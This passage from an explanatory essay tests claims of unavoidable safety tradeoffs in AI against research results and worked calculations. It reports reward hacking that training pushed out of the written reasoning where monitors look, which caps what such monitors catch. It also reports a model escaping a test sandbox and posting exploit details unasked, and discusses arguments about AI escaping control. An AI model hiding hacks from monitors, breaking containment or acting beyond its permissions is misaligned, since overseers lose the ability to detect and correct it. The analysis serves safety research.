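$$\sum_i r_i\left(\frac{p_i}{r_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i p_i - \sum_i r_i = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The average logarithmic change is zero only if the two models are identical, and no model, however capable, can make it positive. This is an illustration from elementary probability, not a published theorem about robustness.

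The following example has two useful outputs and one that is gibberish:

| Output | Reference model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful answer 1 | 0.01 | 0.49 | +5.6 bits |
| Useful answer 2 | 0.01 | 0.49 | +5.6 bits |
| Gibberish | 0.98 | 0.02 | −5.6 bits |

The weighted average is $0.01 \times 5.6 + 0.01 \times 5.6 - 0.98 \times 5.6 \approx -5.4$ bits, which is negative, as the inequality requires. But both useful answers became 49 times more likely and only the gibberish became less likely, so the new model satisfies the law exactly while all of its useful behaviour improves.

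Gibberish plays the same role here as unlimited bandwidth does in continuous-time control, because it can absorb the losses harmlessly. Gibberish is usually plentiful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces), there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, and almost all of them are nonsense. But a good model gives nonsense little probability, so other answers can take only a little from it. Starting from the new model in the table, the first answer can take at most 0.02 of probability from the gibberish, a gain of 0.06 bits. If the first answer's probability rises to 0.9, the second answer keeps at most 0.1 and loses at least 2.3 bits.

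Even then, the loss matters only if we want both answers to the same prompt. If the first answer is correct and the second is wrong, moving probability from the second to the first is an improvement. The probabilities also add up to 1 separately for each prompt, so making a correct answer more likely on one prompt doesn't require making correct answers less likely on others. The fixed sum forces a tradeoff when users who need different outputs send identical prompts, as in the earlier example of ambiguous requests.

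Another weakness is that the weights come from the reference model, and a different choice of weights can reverse the sign of the total. If we count the three outputs in the table equally, the changes add up to +5.6 bits instead of a loss. The task doesn't determine which model should be the reference. Whichever we choose, the weighted average isn't fixed, because it equals $-\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)$, which changes with the new model. Only the total probability is fixed, and it counts useful and useless outputs alike.

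### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Same list for every agent? | Weights independent of the agent? | Fixed total for every agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequency, near a steady state | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the linearised loop meets Bode's premises |
| Spatial frequency in images | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Functions to be learned | Yes | Yes, each function in the basis counts once | Only for linear learners that fit their data exactly |
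| Tasks | Yes, once someone specifies the tasks | Yes, if the environment determines how often each occurs | No, the frontier depends on the agent's capacity |
| Outputs for one prompt | Yes | Probability needs no weights, but the logarithmic average takes them from a reference model | Yes for total probability, no for useful outputs |

Only real frequency meets all three requirements, and only for policies that respond smoothly to physical signals. A robot's trained policy can therefore face a true waterbed effect in its movements. None of these candidates gives a fixed total of useful behaviour for an agent that works with text, so a proof that such an agent must lose on some tasks to gain on others would need a different basis.

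## Testing a tradeoff measured in trained agents

When there is no proof, the evidence for a tradeoff in agents that work with text comes from measurements. Researchers train or modify several models, score each on two goals, and find that the models that do better on one goal do worse on the other. These results describe only the models tested. To find out whether other agents could avoid the tradeoff, we have to build them differently and measure again.

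### A test procedure

The experimenter first fixes the tasks, tools, disturbance class and scoring, then trains several agents with one method, varying the weight on each goal. The best scores on one goal at each level of the other form the method's frontier.

Next, change one thing at a time and trace the frontier again. The comparison has to be at equal scores on one of the goals. If new agents are safer but less helpful, they may simply have moved along the old frontier. If they are safer and equally helpful, the frontier itself has moved. What the researchers changed then indicates what the old tradeoff depended on:

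| Change that moved the frontier | What the old tradeoff depended on |
|---|---|
| Training method | The old method, since the same data and model size allow better results |
| Training data | What the learner had seen, as with the doctor whose records didn't reveal the direction of causation |
| Scale | The agent's capacity, as in Turner and colleagues' tasks |
| Information available in deployment | What the agent could observe (agents without the new information may still face the old limit) |
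| None so far | Unknown, and possibly a limit on every agent |

One agent beyond the old frontier shows that the frontier doesn't limit every agent. Failed attempts can't prove that the limit is universal, because another method may succeed. But an apparent improvement may be luck. The best of a hundred runs probably scored a little above its true level, so researchers should retest it on new tasks before concluding that the frontier has moved.

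A conservation law also needs a total that stays constant. Researchers have to choose the quantity and its weights first, then test them on new agents. If they choose the weights after seeing the results, they can find a nearly constant weighted sum for any two scores that lie near a downward-sloping straight line.

### Safety and helpfulness in agents that use tools

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies the harm an agent can do while carrying out ordinary requests. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and updated the record. Out of 3, this earned 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, the same model asked the user to confirm the dose, which earned 2 for helpfulness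 and 3 for safety.

The task belongs to ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent. Plaut collected attempts at every task from 27 models and paired attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Plaut then trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better attempt in each pair relative to the worse one. Some runs trained for safety alone, some for helpfulness alone, some for one and then the other, and some for the average of the two. Plaut reserved half of the tasks for testing, and the model that scored the tests was never the one that had scored the training pairs.

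Safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions. Plaut plotted each trained model's change in safety against its change in helpfulness, and the points lay near a downward-sloping straight line that accounts for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training for both goals at once also produced a point near the line.

#### What the line leaves untested

A straight line is what we would expect if training mainly changed how often a model asks before it acts. Take the scores from the metformin task, and suppose that a model asks with probability $q$ and otherwise acts at once. Its average scores are

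$$\text{safety} = 1 + 2q, \qquad \text{helpfulness} = 3 - q$$

Every value of $q$ gives a point on the same line, so R² is exactly 1, and safety plus twice the helpfulness is always 7. Neither the perfect fit nor the constant sum limits what agents can score, because according to Plaut, an agent that uses its tools to work out a safe approach and then acts typically scores 3 on both goals, which makes the sum 9. Testing a thousand more models that differed only in $q$ would estimate the line very precisely but would not test this strategy.

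R² measures how closely the trained models follow a line, not whether other models could lie beyond it. Runs of one method tend to share a starting model, data and training procedure, so they may all vary along a single dimension. Plaut's experiment adds some variety by using four starting models and several training settings, but every run used the same method on the same benchmark.

Plaut's data suggest that the tasks don't force the tradeoff. Across the individual attempts in the training data, safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated, with an R² of 0.01. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 both averaged 2.60 for helpfulness, but GPT-4.1 averaged 1.77 for safety and GPT-5.1 2.51. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models that Plaut trained, was well below GPT-5.1 on both measures before training, at 2.25 for helpfulness and 1.39 for safety.

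#### Possible causes

Plaut leaves open why training never produced strategies like GPT-5.1's. The cause could be a general weakness of direct preference optimisation, too little data, a fundamental interaction between safety and helpfulness, or something else. Too little data may explain the runs that trained for both goals, because far fewer pairs differed by 2 points on the average of the two scores.

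The helpfulness training may also have been weak. Plaut compared models trained only for safety with models trained only for helpfulness, and measured how much of the gap between them remained after a second round of training. On average, 84% of the safety advantage remained after later training for helpfulness, but only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness advantage remained after later training for safety. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective, but hasn't ruled it out. If it was ineffective, we can't use these runs to determine how far both scores could rise together.

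GPT-5.1's scores rule out one version of the fundamental interaction, in which every agent on this benchmark has to stay near Plaut's line. The interaction could still bind only small models, since GPT-5.1 differs from the four trained models in method, data and probably size. To separate these factors, researchers could train the same four models on many more examples of safe and helpful behaviour, then change the method while keeping that data, and then repeat both steps with larger models.

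### Reducing one bias at a time

Plaut's models at least gained on one goal when they lost on the other. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested the stronger expectation that correcting one social bias in a language model inevitably disturbs others. In 160 experiments, they applied four techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting one bias at a time (gender, profession, race or religion). After each experiment, they measured all four biases.

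Two of the techniques estimate a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the bias and remove it, either in one layer or in the last five. The third, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights, and the fourth adds an instruction to the prompt. The test, StereoSet, gives the model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and compares the probabilities of three continuations. One continuation fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is unrelated. The coherence score $C$ is the percentage of cases in which the model finds a meaningful continuation more likely than the unrelated one. The stereotype score $B$ is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The overall score combines them:

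$$\text{overall} = C \times \frac{\min(B,\,100 - B)}{50}$$

The overall score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 33 of the 160 experiments (20.6%). The overall scores for the other three biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 measurements.

The overall score can fall without any increase in bias, so these figures are not enough to show a waterbed effect, though they resemble one. A model with $C = 90$ and $B = 60$ scores 72. If the technique damages the model's language and lowers $C$ to 80 while $B$ stays at 60, the score falls to 64. Coherence did fall in seven of the ten models, and the smaller models generally lost more.

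The average results also fit general damage better than an exchange of one bias for another. Targeting bias about professions lowered the overall score for professions, the category it was meant to improve, by 3.16 points on average. Targeting bias about race lowered the score for race by an average of 1.70 points and the score for professions by 3.20.

Chand and colleagues found that, on the stereotype score alone, many interventions reduced the targeted stereotypes while increasing others, but some reduced both. Those cases contradict the idea that a reduction always makes something else worse, although they need a check on coherence. Among the three largest beneficial side effects, all from BiasEdit, coherence rose in two and fell by more than 20% in the third.

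Small samples make the side effects harder to interpret. StereoSet has only 78 usable examples about religion, compared with 976 about race, so one changed preference moves the religion score by 1.3 points. The largest side effects in both directions were on religion. Chand and colleagues attribute this partly to how closely religion is linked to other topics in the training text, but acknowledge the small number of examples may have exaggerated these effects.

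### Defences that increase other risks

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Defender to Devil?*, asked the same question about safety, fairness and privacy. Their framework, CrossRiskEval, compares a model before and after a defence on nine measures of risk, three for each area. They tested 14 published models with 12 different defences and repeated each measurement five times. A side effect counts as a conflict if another risk rises significantly and as a synergy if it falls significantly. Adding up their results for the risks that each defence didn't target gives:

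| Purpose of the defence | Other risk rose | Other risk fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (5 models) | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Fairness (4 models) | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Privacy (5 models) | 16 | 3 | 11 |

Conflicts outnumbered synergies 53 to 10, but their pattern varied. Beaver-7B, a model trained for safety, became 83% less likely to answer requests for private information and made 31% fewer errors in recognising stereotypes, but its leakage of email addresses from training data rose by 3%. Another safety defence increased a Mistral model's leakage by 52% and doubled its errors in recognising stereotypes.

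The fairness defences are particularly informative because they worsened two errors that usually trade off. DAMA-7B, a version of Llama 2 edited to reduce gender stereotypes, complied with 72% more harmful requests than the original and refused 20% more harmless ones. Both errors increased because the edit made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The testing bound for refusals can't explain this joint increase.

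The percentages can't be meaningfully added because each is relative to its own starting value. A 50% rise from 2% is 1 percentage point, while a 10% fall from 50% is 5 points. Meng and colleagues don't propose weights that would make the nine risks comparable, and without such weights we can't check whether the total stays constant.

Another, simpler reason these experiments don't trace a frontier is that each defence was trained for only one goal. If nothing in the training protects privacy, a loss of privacy may result from that omission, so it doesn't show that fairness requires the loss. The same objection applies to Chand and colleagues' techniques, most of which target a single bias without accounting for the others. A test of the tradeoff would train for both goals and look for the best combinations.

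#### Neurons with opposite effects

Meng and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They raised the activity of each neuron from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and added up the effect on the probability of a risky output. A few neurons increased one risk and decreased another. In a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, about 458 neurons mattered most for fairness, and 26 neurons had opposite effects on fairness and privacy. Most defences changed the activity of such neurons in a direction that matched the change in the measured risk.

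This is a plausible mechanism for the conflicts, though the agreement in direction doesn't prove that these neurons caused them. The mechanism would also depend on how a particular network stores what it has learned. A different network, or the same one after different training, might store the same knowledge in separate places. Meng and colleagues suggest fine-tuning that avoids the shared neurons, but leave this for future work.

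#### Separating truthfulness from refusal

In October 2025, other researchers tested a remedy of this kind for a conflict between truthfulness and refusal. They found that making a model more factually accurate often weakened its refusal of harmful requests, and traced this to model components that carry information about both truthfulness and refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals for the same reason.

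Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, to tell the features for refusal apart from those for hallucination. It then keeps fine-tuning at right angles to the refusal features. The basic operation is a projection. If $g$ is the change that training would make and $u$ is a direction of length 1 to protect, training applies

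$$g' = g - (g \cdot u)\,u$$

For example, if $g = (3, 4)$ and the protected direction is the first axis, then $g' = (0, 4)$. The model can still learn anything that doesn't require movement along the first axis. This example loses one of its two dimensions, but a network's internal activity has thousands, so protecting a few usually leaves plenty of room to learn.

With this method, the models kept refusing harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and kept their performance on commonsense reasoning. The earlier fine-tuning method therefore caused at least part of the conflict. The new method would fail on a task where improving accuracy required changing the model along the protected directions, and these tests can't rule that out for every task.

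### Frontiers that moved or changed shape

Comparing several methods on the same problem tests a tradeoff better than running one method many times. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways to teach a model something new without letting unwanted behaviour spread beyond the training examples. Only a small amount of data showing the behaviour to be preserved was available. All seven methods faced a tradeoff between learning the new ability and preserving good behaviour, but some achieved better combinations of the two than others. Mixing the examples of good behaviour into the training data wasn't enough. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which discourages the model from changing its outputs on those examples, did better than more sophisticated methods.

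The tradeoff persisted across seven methods, which is a reason to take it seriously. But a simple change of method moved the frontier, so the weaker methods were not at a limit, and the comparison gives no evidence that the strongest one was.

The shape of a frontier matters as well as its position. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Representation Engineering*, analysed steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity to encourage some behaviour. Under the assumptions of their model, the desired behaviour increases in proportion to the length $r$ of the vector, while the harm to the model's general helpfulness grows with $r^2$:

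$$\text{gain} \approx a\,r, \qquad \text{loss} \approx b\,r^2$$

Suppose steering with strength 1 gains 10 points of the desired behaviour and loses 1 point of helpfulness. Strength 2 then gains 20 points and loses 4, and strength 5 gains 50 and loses 25. The average loss per point gained rises from 0.1 at strength 1 to 0.5 at strength 5, so no weighted sum of the two scores with fixed weights stays constant. Someone who tested only strong steering would overestimate the loss of helpfulness needed for a modest improvement.

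Under these formulas, a steering vector with twice the $a$ and the same $b$ would produce the same gain at half the strength and with a quarter of the loss. The analysis applies only to steering and doesn't rule out another method that produces the same behaviour with less harm.

In reinforcement learning, GIFT, a method from April 2026, made policies more stable with comparable task performance. The earlier policies therefore had room to become more stable without losing reward. Svedlund and colleagues' motor controllers had even more room to improve, since learning a model of the motor first made them up to 49 times faster under the same limits on sensitivity.

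### Penalising written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating. In reinforcement learning, cheating usually means reward hacking, which is earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. If developers penalise a model for mentioning such shortcuts in its reasoning, the model may stop taking them or just stop mentioning them.

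Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes evidence that this kind of pressure affected the written reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

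The last two figures are shares of all the hacks, and not rates per task. We can combine them with the 26% increase if we assume that the number of hacks grew in proportion to the associated features:

| For every 100 hacks at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by about 10%. The 61% drop in hacking-related words is much larger than the drop in mentioned hacks, so the model may also have written less about each hack it still mentioned.

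#### What a conservation claim would need

The estimated total number of hacks rose, so this isn't a waterbed effect. The shares of mentioned and unmentioned hacks add up to 100% both times, but they would in any run, even one with almost no hacking.

To establish a law, a researcher would have to choose a quantity, such as the number of hacks per thousand tasks, and fix the tasks and the grader. The training would then have to be repeated with several penalty strengths, including none, and with other training methods. If the number of hacks stayed the same while only the mentions varied, a law would be a reasonable guess, but it would still need a proof that covers methods nobody has tried.

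#### An explanation from the rewards

Ordinary incentives explain the result without any law. Suppose that a hack earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the penalty is 0.5. The model's average reward then depends on what the developers penalise:

| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning a hack | Penalty for any hack | Grader repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
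| Hack, mentioned | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hack, not mentioned | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

When mentioning a hack is penalised, hacking without mentioning it earns the most reward, so training makes unmentioned hacks more common. If the developers could penalise every hack, or repair the grader so that hacks earn no reward, honest attempts would earn the most and both kinds of hack would become rarer. Unmentioned hacks therefore don't have to increase when mentioned hacks decrease.

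The penalty for any hack works only if the developers can detect hacks from the solutions themselves. If they detect a fraction $d$ of hacks, a hack earns $1 - 0.5d$ on average, which is less than 0.6 only when $d$ is above 0.8. A larger penalty lowers this threshold. With a penalty of 2, detecting just over 20% of hacks would be enough, provided that the developers rarely penalize honest attempts by mistake.

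In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the 26% increase in signs of hacking, because training with a flawed grader can make hacks more common even when nobody penalises the reasoning.

The case also illustrates how developers can damage a sensor by training against it, here the written reasoning they use to measure the model. A monitor that recognises a hack only when the reasoning mentions it could have caught up to 88.8% of the hacks at the start of training, but no more than 63.6% at the end, however intelligent it was. That ceiling comes from the way this model was trained, and a monitor that also examined the solutions could exceed it.

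### Comparing cheating rates across models

Comparing finished models from different developers can rule out some claims about cheating, but it can't explain why the models differ. Suppose a safety test runs five models through 25 scenarios, and they cheat in 1%, 4%, 8%, 50% and 60% of runs.

The results for models A, B and C rule out any law that forces every agent to cheat in at least a tenth of these runs. Apart from sampling error, any minimum cheating rate for this set of scenarios is at most about 1%, so not every agent has to cheat as often as models D and E do.

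Small differences would be weaker evidence. If the testers ran every scenario equally often, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a cheating rate of 4%, so the gap between models A and B could come from a single scenario. Model D, by contrast, must have cheated in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios, because cheating every time in 12 would give a rate of only 48%.

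A developer couldn't tell from the rates why the models differ, because models from different companies usually differ in method, data, scale and the software around them, and even two models from one company may differ in several of these. To find the cause, the developer would have to test versions of one model that differ in only one way, as Yuan and colleagues did with safety training.

We also can't tell from a low cheating rate whether the model got worse in other ways. An agent that gave up on every task would never cheat, just as a controller that does nothing never amplifies a disturbance. To look for a tradeoff, we would need to know how often each model succeeds honestly in the same scenarios, and how often it fails in other ways that might have increased. If the model that cheats least also solves the most tasks honestly, its developers have found a better combination than the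 others. If it gives up more often, it may only be at a different point on the same frontier.

Even with a second score, comparing finished models can mislead us about whether any one of them faces a tradeoff. In Plaut's results, GPT-5.1 is both safer and more helpful than Llama 3.1 8B, yet every attempt to make Llama and the other three models safer traded away helpfulness. A developer who has only a small model and Plaut's method may well face that tradeoff, even though other developers have already built agents that are both safer and more helpful.

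## Judging informal waterbed claims about AI

Many claims about unavoidable tradeoffs in AI come with neither a proof nor a measurement. We can still test such a claim by trying to state it as a theorem, which means specifying the controllers, the plant, the disturbances, and the total or threshold that supposedly stays fixed. Usually at least one of these is missing, and the claim's defenders would have to supply it.

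### Robust yet fragile

Engineers and biologists often describe complex systems as robust yet fragile, meaning that a system built to withstand expected problems becomes more vulnerable to unexpected ones. The corresponding claim about AI is that training an agent against known failures makes it worse at handling unknown ones.

*Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1998) illustrates the idea with a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each site holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one site, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the average share of sites that still hold trees afterwards. In a large forest planted at random, the yield starts to fall once trees fill more than about 59% of the sites, because one connected cluster then spans the forest. At 90%, nearly all the trees are connected, so a spark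 has a 90% chance of burning almost everything, and the yield is about $0.9 - 0.9^2 = 0.09$.

A designer who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle made most sparks land near one corner and added trees one at a time, each at the site that gave the highest expected yield. This produced compact blocks of trees separated by firebreaks, with small blocks where sparks were common and large ones where they were rare. The yield rose above 0.9, but only for the expected pattern of sparks. If sparks fall evenly on a layout optimised for a bell-shaped pattern, fires of each size become more common in proportion to that size. A single tree growing in a firebreak also lets fire spread to the next block. In a random forest, the pattern of sparks makes no difference on average.

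A simpler forest shows where this tradeoff comes from. Suppose that firebreaks of negligible width divide a long strip of trees into 12 blocks, and that the designer expects 90% of sparks to land in the left half. The best layout has nine equal blocks on the left and three on the right. The table compares its average losses with those of 12 equal blocks:

| Sparks that land in the left half | Burnt with 9 + 3 blocks | Burnt with 12 equal blocks |
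|---|---|---|
| 90%, as expected | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 8.3% |

Let the strip have length 1, and let $b(x)$ be the share of it that burns when a spark lands at $x$. A block of length $\ell$ contributes $\ell \times 1/\ell = 1$ to the following integral, so every layout with 12 blocks satisfies

$$\int_0^1 \frac{dx}{b(x)} = 12$$

This simple example obeys a true conservation law. The controllers are layouts that divide a strip into 12 blocks, the plant is the strip, where fire spreads through a whole block, and the disturbance is one spark at any point. If a layout loses less than a twelfth of the strip to a spark at some points, it must lose more than a twelfth to a spark at others.

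However, the total depends on the number of blocks, so an extra firebreak raises it. A fire crew that responds to the spark is outside the class of controllers. In Carlson and Doyle's grid, the same kind of sum gives the number of separate clusters, which can differ between two forests with equally many trees, so the total isn't fixed for a given density. Their model shows that designs optimised for one pattern of sparks are fragile under another.

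Designers can choose a less fragile layout. In the strip, 12 equal blocks lose 1.7 percentage points more than the optimised layout if the forecast is right, but 7.2 points less if it is exactly wrong. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often accept less than the peak yield to protect against design flaws or several sparks at once.

The claim about AI doesn't identify a fixed resource, like the firebreaks, that protection against known failures and protection against unknown ones must share. Training an agent on misspelt instructions might use up some of a small model's capacity, but it might also teach the agent to recover meaning from unclear text in general, which would help with errors nobody had listed.

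Doyle has since worked on designs that relieve some tradeoffs. In a statement in the workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), he argues that layered control can be robust even when the hardware is slow and sparsely connected. The brain is one example, with slow planning in the cortex and fast reactions in the spinal cord. He says some constraints are unavoidable, but designers deliberately add others to gain freedom elsewhere. An operating system, for instance, makes programs follow fixed rules so that the same program can run on many different machines.

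The shower could have layers too. A thermostatic valve next to the shower head could react quickly enough to cancel the ten-second temperature swings. The person, who reacts five seconds late, would only choose the target temperature, which the valve can't determine by itself. Bode's law still applies to the valve's own loop, but the much shorter delay makes the limit less restrictive. The valve also changes the plant, because it adds a sensor and an actuator. If the sensors and actuators stay the same, a universal limit already covers any layered controller. Doyle's short statement suggests an approach for AI agents but gives no measurements for them, so it doesn't establish how much they would gain.

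### The limits-to-control argument

The systems theorist Forrest Landry makes a more ambitious claim, that no AI, however intelligent, could contain its side effects forever. He argues that even an AI that began with good goals would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people. Supporters of the argument call this process substrate-needs convergence.

*Limits to Control* (2025), a page by Remmelt Ellen, one of these supporters, defines a fundamental limit as an absolute limit on a system's capacity to reach some states rather than others. The limit has to follow from physics or from how information travels in the system, and not merely from practical obstacles. With Ellen's other definitions, the claim takes this form:

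- **Controllers:** every possible method of control, including an AI's control over its own parts.
- **Plant:** machinery that keeps learning and maintains itself without humans or other living things, together with its surroundings.
- **Disturbances:** all the unforeseen effects of that machinery over hundreds of years or longer.
- **Threshold:** the control needed to keep conditions survivable for humans is greater than the control any system can have.

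This is unusually complete for an informal argument, but nobody has given a value for either side of the threshold.

Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out the argument in nine steps without endorsing it. It starts from the premise that no system can sense and model everything, so machinery that modifies itself has effects it can't foresee. Some of its parts will then become better at growing and copying themselves than the AI intended, and selection will favour those parts. Step 5 is the claim that preventing this takes more control than any system can have. In the remaining steps, growth-oriented parts take over, and meeting their needs destroys the conditions for life. Making computer chips, for example, requires temperatures and chemicals that kill people. Petillo leaves for elsewhere the proof of step 5, which both supporters and critics in the discussion agreed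 is the crux.

The strongest version of the argument is that selection acts through every physical effect that helps a part persist, whether or not anybody has noticed it, while a controller can correct only what it detects or predicts. Petillo compares harmful parts to cancer cells. The immune system suppresses most of them, but the few that escape can kill the body.

A small calculation shows what step 5 would have to establish. Let $x_t$ be the fraction of parts that have become harmful. At each step, they multiply by $1+g$, monitoring removes a fraction $d$ of them, and accidents add a fraction $u$:

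$$x_{t+1} = (1+g)(1-d)\,x_t + u$$

Suppose that the fraction of harmful parts grows by 10% per step and that accidents add another 0.01 percentage points each step. If monitoring removes 20% of the harmful parts at each step, the fraction levels off at about 0.08%. If it removes only 5%, the fraction doubles about every 16 steps. Removing more than about 9.1% per step keeps harmful parts from accumulating indefinitely, even if new errors never stop arriving. Step 5 therefore requires a proof that, for some kind of harmful part, every possible controller has a removal rate below the threshold.

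Parts that monitoring can't detect at all are the hardest case, because $d$ is then zero. Even these would take about 97 steps to grow from one in a million to one in a hundred. Effects large enough to threaten people should also be large enough to measure, so the outcome depends on whether they could still be corrected in time. The argument doesn't include the rates needed to determine this.

Critics made similar points in the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. One said that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that an AI could work below its full capacity and use the rest for backups that cancel small errors. A supporter cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight even though inspections should have prevented it. That example is good evidence that controls can miss errors, but not that such errors must accumulate until control fails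 altogether.

In the discussion of Ellen's 2023 essay *The Control Problem*, another critic proposed using many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ten safeguards that each fail independently 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times. Ellen replied that this works for systems that stay much the same, but learning machinery keeps changing in ways its original safeguards weren't designed for. This is a serious objection, because a single change that defeats all ten safeguards 1% of the time raises the combined failure rate to about 1%. But it doesn't prove that safety is impossible, since safety would then depend on how often such changes occur.

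The same critic considered the argument a plausible scenario, not a logical proof. A commenter on *Designing for Perpetual Control* added that humanity is also a system that keeps learning and has to control itself, so the same reasoning would apply to it. Petillo answers that humans depend on the living world and suffer when they damage it, while self-sufficient machinery would not. That is a reason to expect humans to correct themselves sooner, but it doesn't prove that machinery can't correct itself.

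Formal work on the question was at an early stage in 2025. The reading list for HΩ's *Limits to Control Workshop* that June included two forthcoming papers, one of them on control limits by Anders Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron. Yampolskiy (2022) had collected arguments from many fields that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, but step 5 requires the stronger conclusion that it can't be controlled well enough.

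### Do restrictions make agents less predictable?

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had got around the restrictions of an isolated test environment to complete a task. It had then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. A later online essay treats the incident as the first clear confirmation of a general rule that restricting a capable agent makes its behaviour less predictable.

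According to the essay, an agent keeps pursuing its goal when something blocks the direct route. In the essay's terms, each new restriction increases "structural tension", which an agent with many possible actions releases in less and less predictable ways. Developers who add capabilities and restrictions together would therefore make the agent less safe, and beyond some level of capability the only reliable restriction would be not to build it.

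The only evidence is this incident, and the essay acknowledges that one case can't confirm a rule and that structural tension still needs a formal definition. It reports that the neuroscientist Karl Friston confirmed that part of the mathematics applies to agents that act in steps, but adds that his confirmation doesn't extend to the claim about restrictions.

To restate the claim, we need a measure of unpredictability. One option is entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify which route the agent took. Suppose an agent has eight routes to its goal and uses one of them 99% of the time, with the other seven equally likely:

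| Restrictions | Entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 bits |
| Usual route blocked | 2.81 bits |
| Usual route and three others blocked | 2 bits |
| All but one route blocked | 0 bits |

The first restriction makes the agent much less predictable, as the essay expects, but further restrictions make it more predictable again, so no single rule can hold for every restriction on this measure. The essay's best defence is that developers can't list every route a capable agent might find. An agent whose known routes are all blocked might invent a new one, and how often that happens has to be measured.

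A fair test would run the same model on the same tasks many times with different numbers of restrictions, and compare how widely its actions vary. The incident included no such comparison. Without the isolation, the model might not have needed an exploit, but it might still have posted something nobody requested.

### Four recurring errors

One common error is to treat a limit of some methods as a limit of all methods. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) analyses training methods that preserve support, meaning they never reduce a possible output's probability to exactly zero. If a model deletes a user's files once in a million runs, such training can make this rarer but can't rule it out. The paper states which methods it covers. It would be wrong to cite it as proof that no agent can be kept from deleting files, because an agent without permission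 to delete anything can't do so, whatever text it produces.

Some arguments change the disturbance class midway. *Limits to Control* defines "long term" as perpetuity in theory and hundreds of years in practice, and the two definitions can give opposite answers. In a comment on *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, Ellen requires that the probability of an AI not causing human extinction stay above some high floor. If the risk is a constant one in a million per year, the probability of extinction within 500 years is 0.05%, but over unlimited time extinction is certain. A proof for unlimited time wouldn't settle what happens over 500 years. If the yearly risk instead starts at one in a million and halves every century, the total risk is about 0.02% even over unlimited time.

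Other claims add up harms that have no common unit. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the philosopher Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which more control in some areas tends to come with less in others. For example, an agent that asks before every purchase gives its user more control over spending but less over their time. If it prevents 50 dollars of unwanted purchases and interrupts the user 20 times, we can't say whether total control rose, fell or stayed the same without putting a dollar value on each interruption. The paradox may describe a common pattern, but it doesn't imply that any quantity is conserved.

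People who make waterbed claims can also easily overlook slack. Many systems are safe without complete control, which Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Haider argues that such control is unattainable, which may well be true. Engineers can't predict every load on a bridge either, so they build it to carry several times the heaviest load they expect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly argues that being in control can't mean controlling every component at all times, because no system can counter everything its environment might do.

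### When a moved frontier misleads

The opposite error is to conclude that no limit exists because one frontier moved. Better bearings can move the frontier by making a wheel spin for an hour instead of a minute, but they bring a perpetual motion machine no closer, because conservation of energy does not depend on the quality of the bearings.

The same can happen with a controller. In the earlier entropy floor example, no causal controller could bring the standard deviation of the error below 1. Suppose successive controllers reach 2, 1.6, 1.28 and 1.02. Each is about 20% better than the one before. Another 20% improvement would give 0.82, which is impossible, but one couldn't tell that from the scores alone.

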